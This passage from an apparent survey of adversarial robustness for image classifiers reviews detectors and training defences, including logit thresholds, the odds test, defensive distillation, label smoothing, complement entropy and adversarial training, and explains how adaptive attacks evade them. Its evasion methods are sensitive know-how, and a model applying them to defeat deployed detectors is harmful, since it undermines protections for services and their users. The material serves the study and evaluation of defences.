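They also tried to make the attack produce confident wrong answers while keeping the density above the median. It failed every time on both the reverse-trained network and the ordinary one, so this result is stronger evidence of the attack's limits than of the benefits of reverse training.

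### Logits that are too large

Because softmax can hide extreme logits, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, set a limit on the top logit itself, with a separate threshold for each class:

threshold = Q₃ + k · (Q₃ − Q₁)

A quarter of the correctly classified training pictures have logits below Q₁, and three quarters have logits below Q₃. If Q₁ is 8 and Q₃ is 12 for guacamole, and k is 4, the threshold is 28. The attack that keeps going produces a logit of 60, which exceeds the threshold, but the one that stops early produces a logit of 10.1 and passes.

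With k = 3, the rule flagged at most 0.07 per cent of unmanipulated pictures. With k between 2.2 and 4.9, depending on the network, it flagged none, but the researchers had chosen these values using the same pictures.

They report that the method covers 26 per cent of adversarial examples on MNIST, 68 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 75 to 89 per cent on ImageNet. These percentages measure a share of the range of logits, not the share of adversarial examples detected. For each class, they took the highest logit that any attack reached and calculated how much of the range from zero to that logit lay above the threshold. If the highest logit was 100 and the threshold was 28, the coverage would be 72 per cent, even if almost every attack produced a logit below 28.

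Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can avoid detection by keeping the logit below the threshold. They recommend the rule as a first check before other defences. Setting it up takes one pass over the training images, and using it afterwards takes almost no computation.

### How the scores move under noise

One of these detectors measures how the scores change when the service adds random noise to the picture. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) observed in *The Odds are Odd* that noise partly undoes an ordinary attack. The attacker has tuned the changes to the exact pixels, so adding noise tends to move the scores back towards the original class. In an unaltered picture, there is no such change for the noise to undo.

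The detector works with *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, which equals the difference between two logits. For each class i other than the predicted one, it calculates

shift = average of (zᵢ − z_top) over noisy copies − (zᵢ − z_top) for the original picture

Suppose an attacked cat photograph has logits of 14 for guacamole and 10 for cat, so cat is 4 behind. With noise added, the logits average 11.5 and 10.5, so cat is only 1 behind, a shift of 3. If unaltered guacamole pictures shift towards cat by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, this shift is 5 standard deviations above that average. The detector flags a picture if the shift towards any class exceeds that class's threshold. The class whose shift exceeds its threshold by the most is also a good guess at the original label.

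Roth and colleagues found that attacked pictures were on average slightly farther from the nearest class boundary than unaltered ones, so their detector wasn't just picking up pictures close to a boundary.

On a CIFAR-10 network, the detector flagged 99.1 per cent of PGD attacks and 0.2 per cent of unmodified pictures. On five ImageNet networks, it flagged at least 99.6 per cent of attacks and at most 1.9 per cent of unmodified pictures. An extended version correctly predicted the original label for 92.7 per cent of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures.

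Roth and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the noise and looked for changes to a picture that worked on average over 100 noisy copies of it. The detector still caught 71 to 81 per cent of these attacks on three CIFAR-10 networks, and it wrongly flagged 2.8 to 4.5 per cent of unaltered pictures. They concluded that even an attacker aware of the defence could not evade it.

### Adding the detector to the attack

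Two years earlier, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already described a general way to defeat detectors. If the detector calculates a number and compares it with a threshold, the attacker can include that number in the quantity the attack minimises:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (f(x′) + g(x′))

This attack is Carlini and Wagner's usual one with an added term, g, which is positive if the detector would flag the picture and zero otherwise. For a detector that rejects pictures with a non-maximal entropy below 0.8, g could be 0.8 minus the entropy, or zero if that is negative. The attack then searches for a picture that gets the wrong label and has residual probabilities divided evenly enough to pass the detector.

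Carlini and Wagner tried this approach on ten detectors from seven papers. Five added no protection against attackers who knew how the detector worked, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as digits. Detectors that used a second neural network did worst, presumably because an attack that can fool one network can fool two.

Feinman and colleagues' *dropout* detector was the hardest to beat. It runs the network about 30 times with different units randomly switched off and flags the picture if the probabilities vary too much. It caught 95 per cent of attacks on CIFAR-10 when the attackers didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner first tailored an attack to the detector, it still caught 60 per cent. They traced the failure to the detector's use of probabilities, which give an attack poor gradients. They then used logits to attack many versions of the network with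 random units switched off at once, and succeeded 98 per cent of the time. The changes to the picture were five times as large as without the detector but still invisible.

A detector can look stronger than it is if testing stops after the first attack, and this also applies to tests by its own designers. The main detector in Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper looked for unusual fine patterns in the pixels, and their own search found no altered MNIST digit that passed it. Carlini and Wagner found that on MNIST the detector was mostly responding to pixels near the border, which are almost always black in unaltered digits. They evaded it by leaving the fine patterns unchanged.

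An attacker doesn't always need the detector's parameters. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of the dropout-protected MNIST network on different data and attacked the copy. About 90 per cent of the resulting images also fooled the original, and making the changes to the images 15 per cent larger raised this to 98 per cent.

They also recommend that researchers report how many attacks a detector catches at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Even that rate can be too high for a busy service. If one upload in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with this rate flags about 100 unmanipulated pictures for every attack it catches.

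### Copying honest scores

A detector that uses only the logits cannot distinguish two pictures with the same logits. If an attacker can change the cat photograph so that its logits are −1, 1, 0 and 11, the same as those of the real guacamole, the photograph will pass every test in the first table. The open question is whether a small change to the pixels can do this.

An attack can evade the odds test on ordinary networks, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They first worked out why Roth and colleagues' own attack had failed. The detector's statistic is large if noise often changes the label or if the network is unusually confident in it. Attacks that make the smallest possible change end up close to a boundary, where noise easily changes the label. PGD pushes the input far past the boundary and makes the network too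 confident. Averaging PGD over noisy copies makes the label more stable but doesn't remove the excess confidence.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore chose an unaltered picture of another class and minimised the squared distance between its logits and those of the altered picture, instead of maximising the wrong class's score. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17 per cent of the altered pictures. When they also averaged over noisy copies, the detector caught none.

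*Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) describes a similar attack that reproduces the average logits of each class, with and without noise. The paper also introduces a stronger detector, a small neural network that takes as input a picture's logits without added noise and the average logits of its noisy copies. New versions of this detector were then trained on the paper's own attack. The table shows the share of attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that each detector caught when it also flagged 5 per cent of unmanipulated pictures.

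| Detector | Ordinary attack | Attack that copies honest logits | Attack that also targets this detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds test | 99.9% | 2.2% | not tested |
| Neural detector trained on ordinary attacks | 100% | 1.6% | not tested |
| Neural detector trained on copied logits | not tested | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Neural detector retrained over 25 rounds | not tested | 83.1% | 2.9% |

Several of these detectors did worse than flagging pictures at random, which would catch 5 per cent of attacks. The altered pictures looked more normal than unaltered ones because the attack targeted the average of each class, while unaltered pictures vary around it.

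The third row shows that the copies were imperfect, because a detector trained on them could recognise most of them. But the attacker could adapt again each time the defender did, and was still ahead after 25 rounds. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. Their evidence for this broad claim comes from only one network, one set of pictures and a detector with two small hidden layers, but the claim fits Tramèr and colleagues' results.

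The same approach defeated a detector based directly on softmax probabilities. Li and colleagues had proposed the detector in 2019 as part of a more complicated classifier. It rejects any picture whose probabilities are too far from the average for its predicted class. An attack that targeted only the classifier got past the detector about 80 per cent of the time on MNIST and 90 per cent on CIFAR-10. When Tramèr and colleagues matched the internal features of an unaltered CIFAR-10 picture from another class, the attack always succeeded.

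Newer methods that use the same comparison, such as Sikar and colleagues' from 2025, can catch a classifier's mistakes on unmanipulated inputs. But an attacker who makes an input produce typical probabilities would probably evade them.

Reverse cross-entropy was not among the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied or the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated. The best evidence about it here is still Pang and colleagues' own test, in which most of the CIFAR-10 attacks that targeted the detector evaded it. Those attacks penalised low density but were not designed to copy the features of a particular unmanipulated image, so a stronger attack may be possible.

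Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it is difficult to match another class's logits in a network trained on adversarial examples. They leave open how well the odds test would work on such a network. If the two defenses were combined, much of the protection would come from the training, and the test would be used to catch some of the remaining attacks.

### Is detection easier than classification?

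Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting altered pictures and classifying them correctly are closely linked tasks. Researchers had often turned to detection because correct classification seemed too hard, and noticing that something is wrong with a picture sounds easier than working out what it originally showed.

Suppose a detector works perfectly for the cat photograph with a budget of 8 brightness steps. It labels the original "cat", and it either labels every altered version "cat" or rejects it. Anyone with this detector could build a classifier that resists changes of up to 4 steps:

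1. Run the detector on the picture. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search all pictures within 4 steps for one that it accepts, and use the label of that one.

The search must find an image, because the original photograph is within 4 steps and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from the original, so the detector must label it "cat". The same idea appears in error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

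The proof also works in the other direction. Given a classifier that resists changes of 4 steps, one can build a detector for changes of 8 steps by rejecting any picture within 4 steps of one that the classifier labels differently. This detector also rejects some unmanipulated pictures that are close to a boundary between classes.

Nobody could run the search, because there are far too many pictures within 4 steps. Tramèr uses the result to test whether claims about detectors are plausible. If a detector works as claimed at 8 steps, then a classifier with the same accuracy at 4 steps must exist, however slow it is. If that accuracy is far above anything researchers have achieved, either the detector is a breakthrough in classification or its evaluation was too weak. Extra computing time might make such a breakthrough possible, but Tramèr points to evidence that the main obstacle is a lack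 of training data, and the construction needs no extra data.

The results reported for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known at the time. Li and colleagues' results implied at least 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 13 steps, while the best classifier then reached 44 per cent. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks that did not take the detector into account.

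The odds test was one of the two exceptions. Its claimed accuracy of at least 66 per cent at 8 steps was below the 79 per cent that the best classifier achieved at 4 steps, so it would have passed the plausibility test, even though two groups had already reduced its detection rate to almost nothing. Passing the plausibility test is no evidence that a detector works, although failing it is a reason for suspicion.

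The theorem still allows for useful detectors, which could withstand changes twice as large as an equally accurate classifier can. Defences with proven guarantees come close to this. Tramèr cites a detector with a proven accuracy of 37 per cent at 8 steps and a classifier with 39 per cent at 4 steps. The theorem also requires a measure of change under which the size of two changes combined can't exceed the sum of their sizes. The usual measure for a sticker or patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't meet this requirement.

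The accuracies in the theorem are for the worst possible change within the budget. A detector that fails this test could still stop attackers who use standard tools without adapting them, or force others to make larger changes. The theorem also applies only to pictures examined separately, not to monitoring that compares a series of queries.

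## Can training make the small probabilities harder to exploit?

The defences described so far hide or inspect a classifier's scores. Other methods retrain the classifier to change the residual probabilities themselves, by shrinking them toward zero, spreading them evenly over the wrong classes, or matching them to human annotators' uncertainty. Researchers reported that attacks failed more often after each kind of retraining. But an attack can fail simply because its search misses a misclassified input within the perturbation budget, so a defence that only obstructs the search will stop working once someone develops a better search.

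### Defensive distillation

Ordinary distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train a second network of the same size:

1. Train a network with its softmax at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training pictures at that temperature and record its probabilities as soft labels.
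3. Train a new network of the same design on these labels, still at temperature 100.
4. Use the new network at temperature 1.

The soft labels were expected to prevent overfitting, and the high temperature was expected to make the outputs less sensitive to small changes. The test used a targeted attack that makes large changes to at most 112 values in a picture.

| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
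|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| 1 | 91.0% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 24.7% | 67.0% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.1% |

Distillation changed accuracy on unaltered pictures by less than 1.4 percentage points, but it nearly eliminated the gradients that the attack followed. The average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures before distillation, and for 7,908 after distillation at temperature 100.

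Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign of a smoother network, but such tiny values may also come from a problem with the arithmetic. The team used 32-bit numbers, which can't represent any positive value below about 10⁻⁴⁵. Suppose ordinary training gives the cat photograph logits of 10, 5, 3 and −2. At temperature 100, the network needs logits 100 times as large to produce the same probabilities, because softmax divides every logit by 100. The logits stay that large when the developer sets the temperature back to 1.

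| Class | Logit | Probability at temperature 100 | Exact probability at temperature 1 | Stored in 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1,000 | 0.9924 | almost 1 | 1 |
| dog | 500 | 0.0067 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 0 |
| fox | 300 | 0.0009 | 1 × 10⁻³⁰⁴ | 0 |
| guacamole | −200 | 0.000006 | 7 × 10⁻⁵²² | 0 |

This rounding is called *underflow*. Guacamole's probability is now zero, and so is the rate at which it changes with guacamole's logit. A targeted attack can normally avoid this problem by using the logarithm of the probability, but only if the program calculates it directly from the logits, because the logarithm of a probability already rounded to zero has no usable gradient.

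### Recovering the gradient

The underflow affects the probabilities but not the logits, which a white-box attacker can also read. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) confirmed that the logits had grown. The sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in one distilled at temperature 100. Carlini and Wagner then divided the logits by 100 before applying softmax, which restored the gradients.

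With this and two smaller adjustments, the attack on the distilled network reached its target for 96.4 per cent of pictures, changing 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86 per cent of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack to the distilled network, which slightly favours the ordinary one in this comparison, but the results give no sign that distillation added protection.

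Carlini and Wagner soon afterwards published an attack on the logit gap that doesn't need the temperature. They report that it succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 picture they tried. They call the benefit of distillation marginal, which slightly understates it for CIFAR-10, where the average Euclidean size of the change rose from 0.33 to 0.60 for random targets. Even so, an attack that limited the largest change to any colour value needed only about 6 brightness steps, less than the common budget of 8.

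They also varied the training temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the size of the change needed to cause a misclassification. Attack success therefore fell steeply in Papernot and colleagues' results because their attack was weak, not because the wrong classes had become more distant.

An attacker can also avoid the distilled network's gradients by altering inputs to fool an ordinary network, then using them on the distilled one. When the target class led by 40 logit units on the ordinary network, nearly all the altered digits also fooled the distilled one. A lead of 20 was enough to fool a second ordinary network.

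Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distillation also stopped FGSM. Carlini and Wagner found that it still stopped FGSM after they divided the logits by the temperature, but they couldn't explain why. Stopping FGSM doesn't make the network robust, since other attacks found small input changes that caused misclassification. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could evade the original method, linked it to gradient masking (gradients too weak or misleading to guide an attack), and proposed a revised version.

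### Label smoothing

*Label smoothing* makes the target probabilities of the wrong classes equal. It takes a share α of the one-hot label and divides it evenly among all K classes:

smoothed label = (1 − α) × one-hot label + α/K

With four classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing changes the label for a cat to (0.925, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025). Developers adopted the technique to reduce overconfidence and improve accuracy on new pictures, not for security.

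Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, write the loss in terms of Mᵢ, the correct class's logit minus the logit of wrong class i:

loss = (α/K) × (M₁ + M₂ + …) + ln(1 + exp(−M₁) + exp(−M₂) + …)

The logarithm is the ordinary cross-entropy, which always falls as the gaps grow. The added term rises with the gaps, so the loss has a minimum at a finite gap. For the cat photograph, that gap is ln(0.925/0.025), or about 3.6, for each of dog, fox and guacamole.

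Fu and colleagues chose α = 0.9 because it gave the best results against PGD on CIFAR-10. This is very heavy smoothing, with a target of 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of the nine others. As a result, the logits ended up between about −0.08 and 0.7. The table shows the network's accuracy with an attack budget of 8 brightness steps, beside that of two networks trained on adversarial examples.

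| Attack | Label smoothing | Madry and colleagues' adversarial training | TRADES, another form of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
| FGSM | 67.2% | 56.9% | 64.9% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8% | 51.2% | 55.1% |
| MultiTargeted, 18 restarts with different target classes | 25.0% | 50.3% | 52.6% |
| Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size | 6.9% | 49.4% | 53.2% |
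| ODI, 20 restarts from varied starting points | 0.15% | 49.1% | 52.7% |

The label-smoothed network kept almost no accuracy under ODI, while the other two networks lost only a few points between PGD and the strongest attack. In tests with only FGSM and PGD, label smoothing would have seemed the best of the three defences, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

Underflow can't explain PGD's failure here, because the logits are small and PGD doesn't use the gradient's length. Fu and colleagues suggest that the gradient near the original image often points in a poor direction. Starting the attack from a different point helped most, and larger steps also helped, but replacing cross-entropy with a margin loss in ordinary PGD made almost no difference. Adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary network also got past the defence.

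Lighter smoothing may still help slightly. *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (2024) used AutoAttack to test several training methods and reported an improvement from label smoothing of 2.12 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 per cent on CIFAR-100.

### Complement entropy

Label smoothing sets both the total residual probability and how it is divided among the wrong classes. *Complement Objective Training* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes without setting their total, so the correct class can still approach a probability of 1. The aim is to keep any single wrong class from being probable enough to compete with the correct one. The method's *complement entropy* is the same measure as Pang and colleagues' non-maximal entropy, except that it leaves out the correct class instead of the predicted one. Unlike reverse cross-entropy, the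 method keeps the ordinary labels. Each training step has two updates, one to lower the ordinary cross-entropy and one to raise the complement entropy. Training takes about 1.6 times as long.

On CIFAR-10, the method reduced a ResNet-110's error under FGSM from 62.2 to 52.7 per cent. But Chen, Wang and colleagues computed the attack from the sum of both objectives' gradients, whereas a real attacker could leave out the complement gradient. They suggest that this gradient may push the attack away from its best direction, which would partly explain the lower error.

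Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, combined the two objectives into one:

loss = p_correct^β × (q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + …) / ln(K − 1)

Here q₁, q₂ and so on are the wrong classes' shares of their combined probability. (The paper prints the opposite sign, but this version matches its stated range of −1 to 0.) With β = 1/3, the loss for the cat photograph is about −0.34. If dog, fox and guacamole shared the same residual total equally, the loss would be almost −1. The factor in front keeps the flattening weak until the network has some confidence in the correct class.

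They promoted the method as "adversarial defense for free" because it needs no adversarial examples in training. The table shows the accuracy that remains on CIFAR-10 when an attack can change each pixel value by up to about 10 brightness steps.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Complement objective training | Guided complement entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14.8% | 33.6% | 41.2% |
| Iterative gradient sign, 10 steps | 0.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
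| Iterative with momentum, 40 steps | 0% | 0% | 15.4% |
| PGD, 40 steps from a random start | 0% | not tested | 5.9% |

The gain shrinks as the attacks get stronger. Accuracy fell to 0.8 per cent under Carlini and Wagner's attack, although this result is less informative because the attack has no fixed perturbation budget. When Chen, Liang and colleagues added their loss to adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 41.50 to 41.57 per cent, which is too small a difference to show that flattening the probabilities of the wrong classes helped.

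### Checking for masked gradients

Researchers can detect many cases of gradient masking by changing the attack and seeing whether the results still make sense.

| Check | What to expect without masking | Example of a warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Take more, smaller steps | Accuracy falls or stays about the same | With label smoothing, it rose from 64.0 to 74.8 per cent when PGD went from 10 steps to 20 |
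| Raise the budget | Accuracy falls towards zero | With guided complement entropy on MNIST, the momentum attack left 39.8 per cent at a budget of 0.2 and 38.8 per cent at 0.3 |
| Start from a random point | Accuracy changes little | On that MNIST network, PGD from a random start left 2.2 per cent at 0.3 |
| Transfer examples from an ordinary network | Fewer attacks succeed than with direct access | Transferred examples beat defensive distillation when direct attacks had failed |
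| Search without gradients | The attack does no better than PGD | Square Attack did far better than PGD on one of Andriushchenko and colleagues' MNIST networks |

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines several of these checks. It runs two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, a search for the nearest class boundary, and Square Attack.

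### Separate sigmoids

With separate sigmoids, the scores no longer have to sum to one. Like sparsemax, separate sigmoids don't change which altered pictures fool the classifier if the logits and the rule for choosing the label stay the same.

Sigmoid outputs can even make a score-based attack easier. Guacamole's logit of −2 gives a sigmoid score of 0.1192. Raising the logit by 0.05 gives 0.1246, a change the attacker can see in scores rounded to three decimal places. With softmax, the attacker would need 43 such steps to see any change at four decimal places. A network trained with sigmoids would learn different logits, so the advantage could be smaller.

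The decision rule can matter more. If a service returns every label with a sigmoid score above 0.5, an attacker who wants only "guacamole" must raise guacamole's logit above zero and push cat's below zero. With softmax, raising guacamole's logit past 10 is enough, even if cat's doesn't move. The sigmoid rule makes the attacker's task more specific, but it doesn't make the logits less sensitive to changes in the picture.

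### Human soft labels

Label smoothing gives dog and guacamole the same probability when the image shows a cat. Human labels reflect that dog is the more plausible mistake, and Peterson and colleagues reported that networks trained on the CIFAR-10H human labels were "significantly more resistant to adversarial attacks".

The networks also improved on unaltered pictures. Averaged over eight network designs, accuracy rose from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent on pictures of related things, such as an ibex in place of a deer. Cross-entropy improved much more, by 29 and 38 per cent respectively. The networks classified only slightly more pictures correctly, but they gave the correct class more probability when they were wrong.

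This difference matters when researchers measure robustness by the loss, as *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* does after an FGSM attack. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.001 in one network and 0.2 in another, and both now predict "dog". The losses are 6.9 and 1.6, so the second network looks far more robust, although the attack produced the wrong label in both.

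Human labels also warrant caution as a defence because people agree or nearly agree on most CIFAR-10 photographs, which makes the human labels for those photographs almost the same as one-hot labels. Peterson and colleagues also made their claim before AutoAttack existed. Label smoothing looked strong under PGD but failed under better attacks, so a convincing test of human labels would need attacks with restarts and a search that doesn't use gradients.

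### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* doesn't prescribe what the residual probabilities should be. It trains the network on attacked pictures with their correct labels. The objective is

minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label and δ for a change within the perturbation budget. The inner maximum is an attack, usually PGD, that searches for the most damaging change to each picture. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the changed pictures. The attack has to start again whenever the weights change, so with 10 attack steps, each update takes about 11 gradient calculations instead of one.

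The method also changes how confident the network should be. Suppose there are only two classes, cat leads dog by 5 logit units, and the worst change within the budget reduces that lead by 6. The network then labels the attacked picture "dog", with a loss of ln(1 + e¹), or 1.31. Doubling all the logits would double both the lead and the reduction, raising the loss to 2.13, while halving them would lower the loss to 0.97.

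Doubling the logits would have reduced the loss for this picture in ordinary training, but in adversarial training larger logits help only if the correct class still has the highest logit after the attack. For pictures that the network still misclassifies under attack, adversarial training therefore favours smaller logits and larger residual probabilities. Halving the logits raises dog's probability on the unaltered picture from 0.0067 to 0.076. Defensive distillation instead made the residual probabilities vanish, but it did not make the network robust.

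Training can protect the picture by making cat's lead less sensitive to the pixels. If the worst change reduced the lead by 3 instead of 6, cat would still be ahead by 2. Lowering confidence alone doesn't help, since halving the logits leaves the picture's label under attack unchanged.

The results hold up much better under stronger attacks. In Fu, Chen and colleagues' tests, Madry and colleagues' network had 49.1 per cent accuracy after the strongest attack, about 2 points less than after 20-step PGD. For four CIFAR-10 models designed to resist changes of limited Euclidean size, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.4 to 3.9 points lower than originally reported.

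Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Fu, Chen and colleagues' undefended network classified 95.4 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 86.8 and 84.9 per cent for the two adversarially trained networks. One likely reason is that the training discourages the use of non-robust features, which help with unaltered pictures. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is still about 6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary classifier.

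The protection also weakens as the attack budget grows. A network that Chen, Liang and colleagues adversarially trained with the usual cross-entropy loss was 41.5 per cent accurate under PGD with a budget of about 10 brightness steps, but only 12.9 per cent accurate with a budget of about 20.

Some developers combine adversarial training with soft labels. *Soften to Defend* (2024) refines the labels during training and reports gains under both AutoAttack and PGD. But *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) warns that label smoothing can mask gradients even in an adversarially trained network. It demonstrates this with a version that kept high accuracy on ordinary pictures and did better against PGD, partly because the smoothing made the attack fail. The paper also finds that some smoothing can improve robustness, while too much can reduce it.
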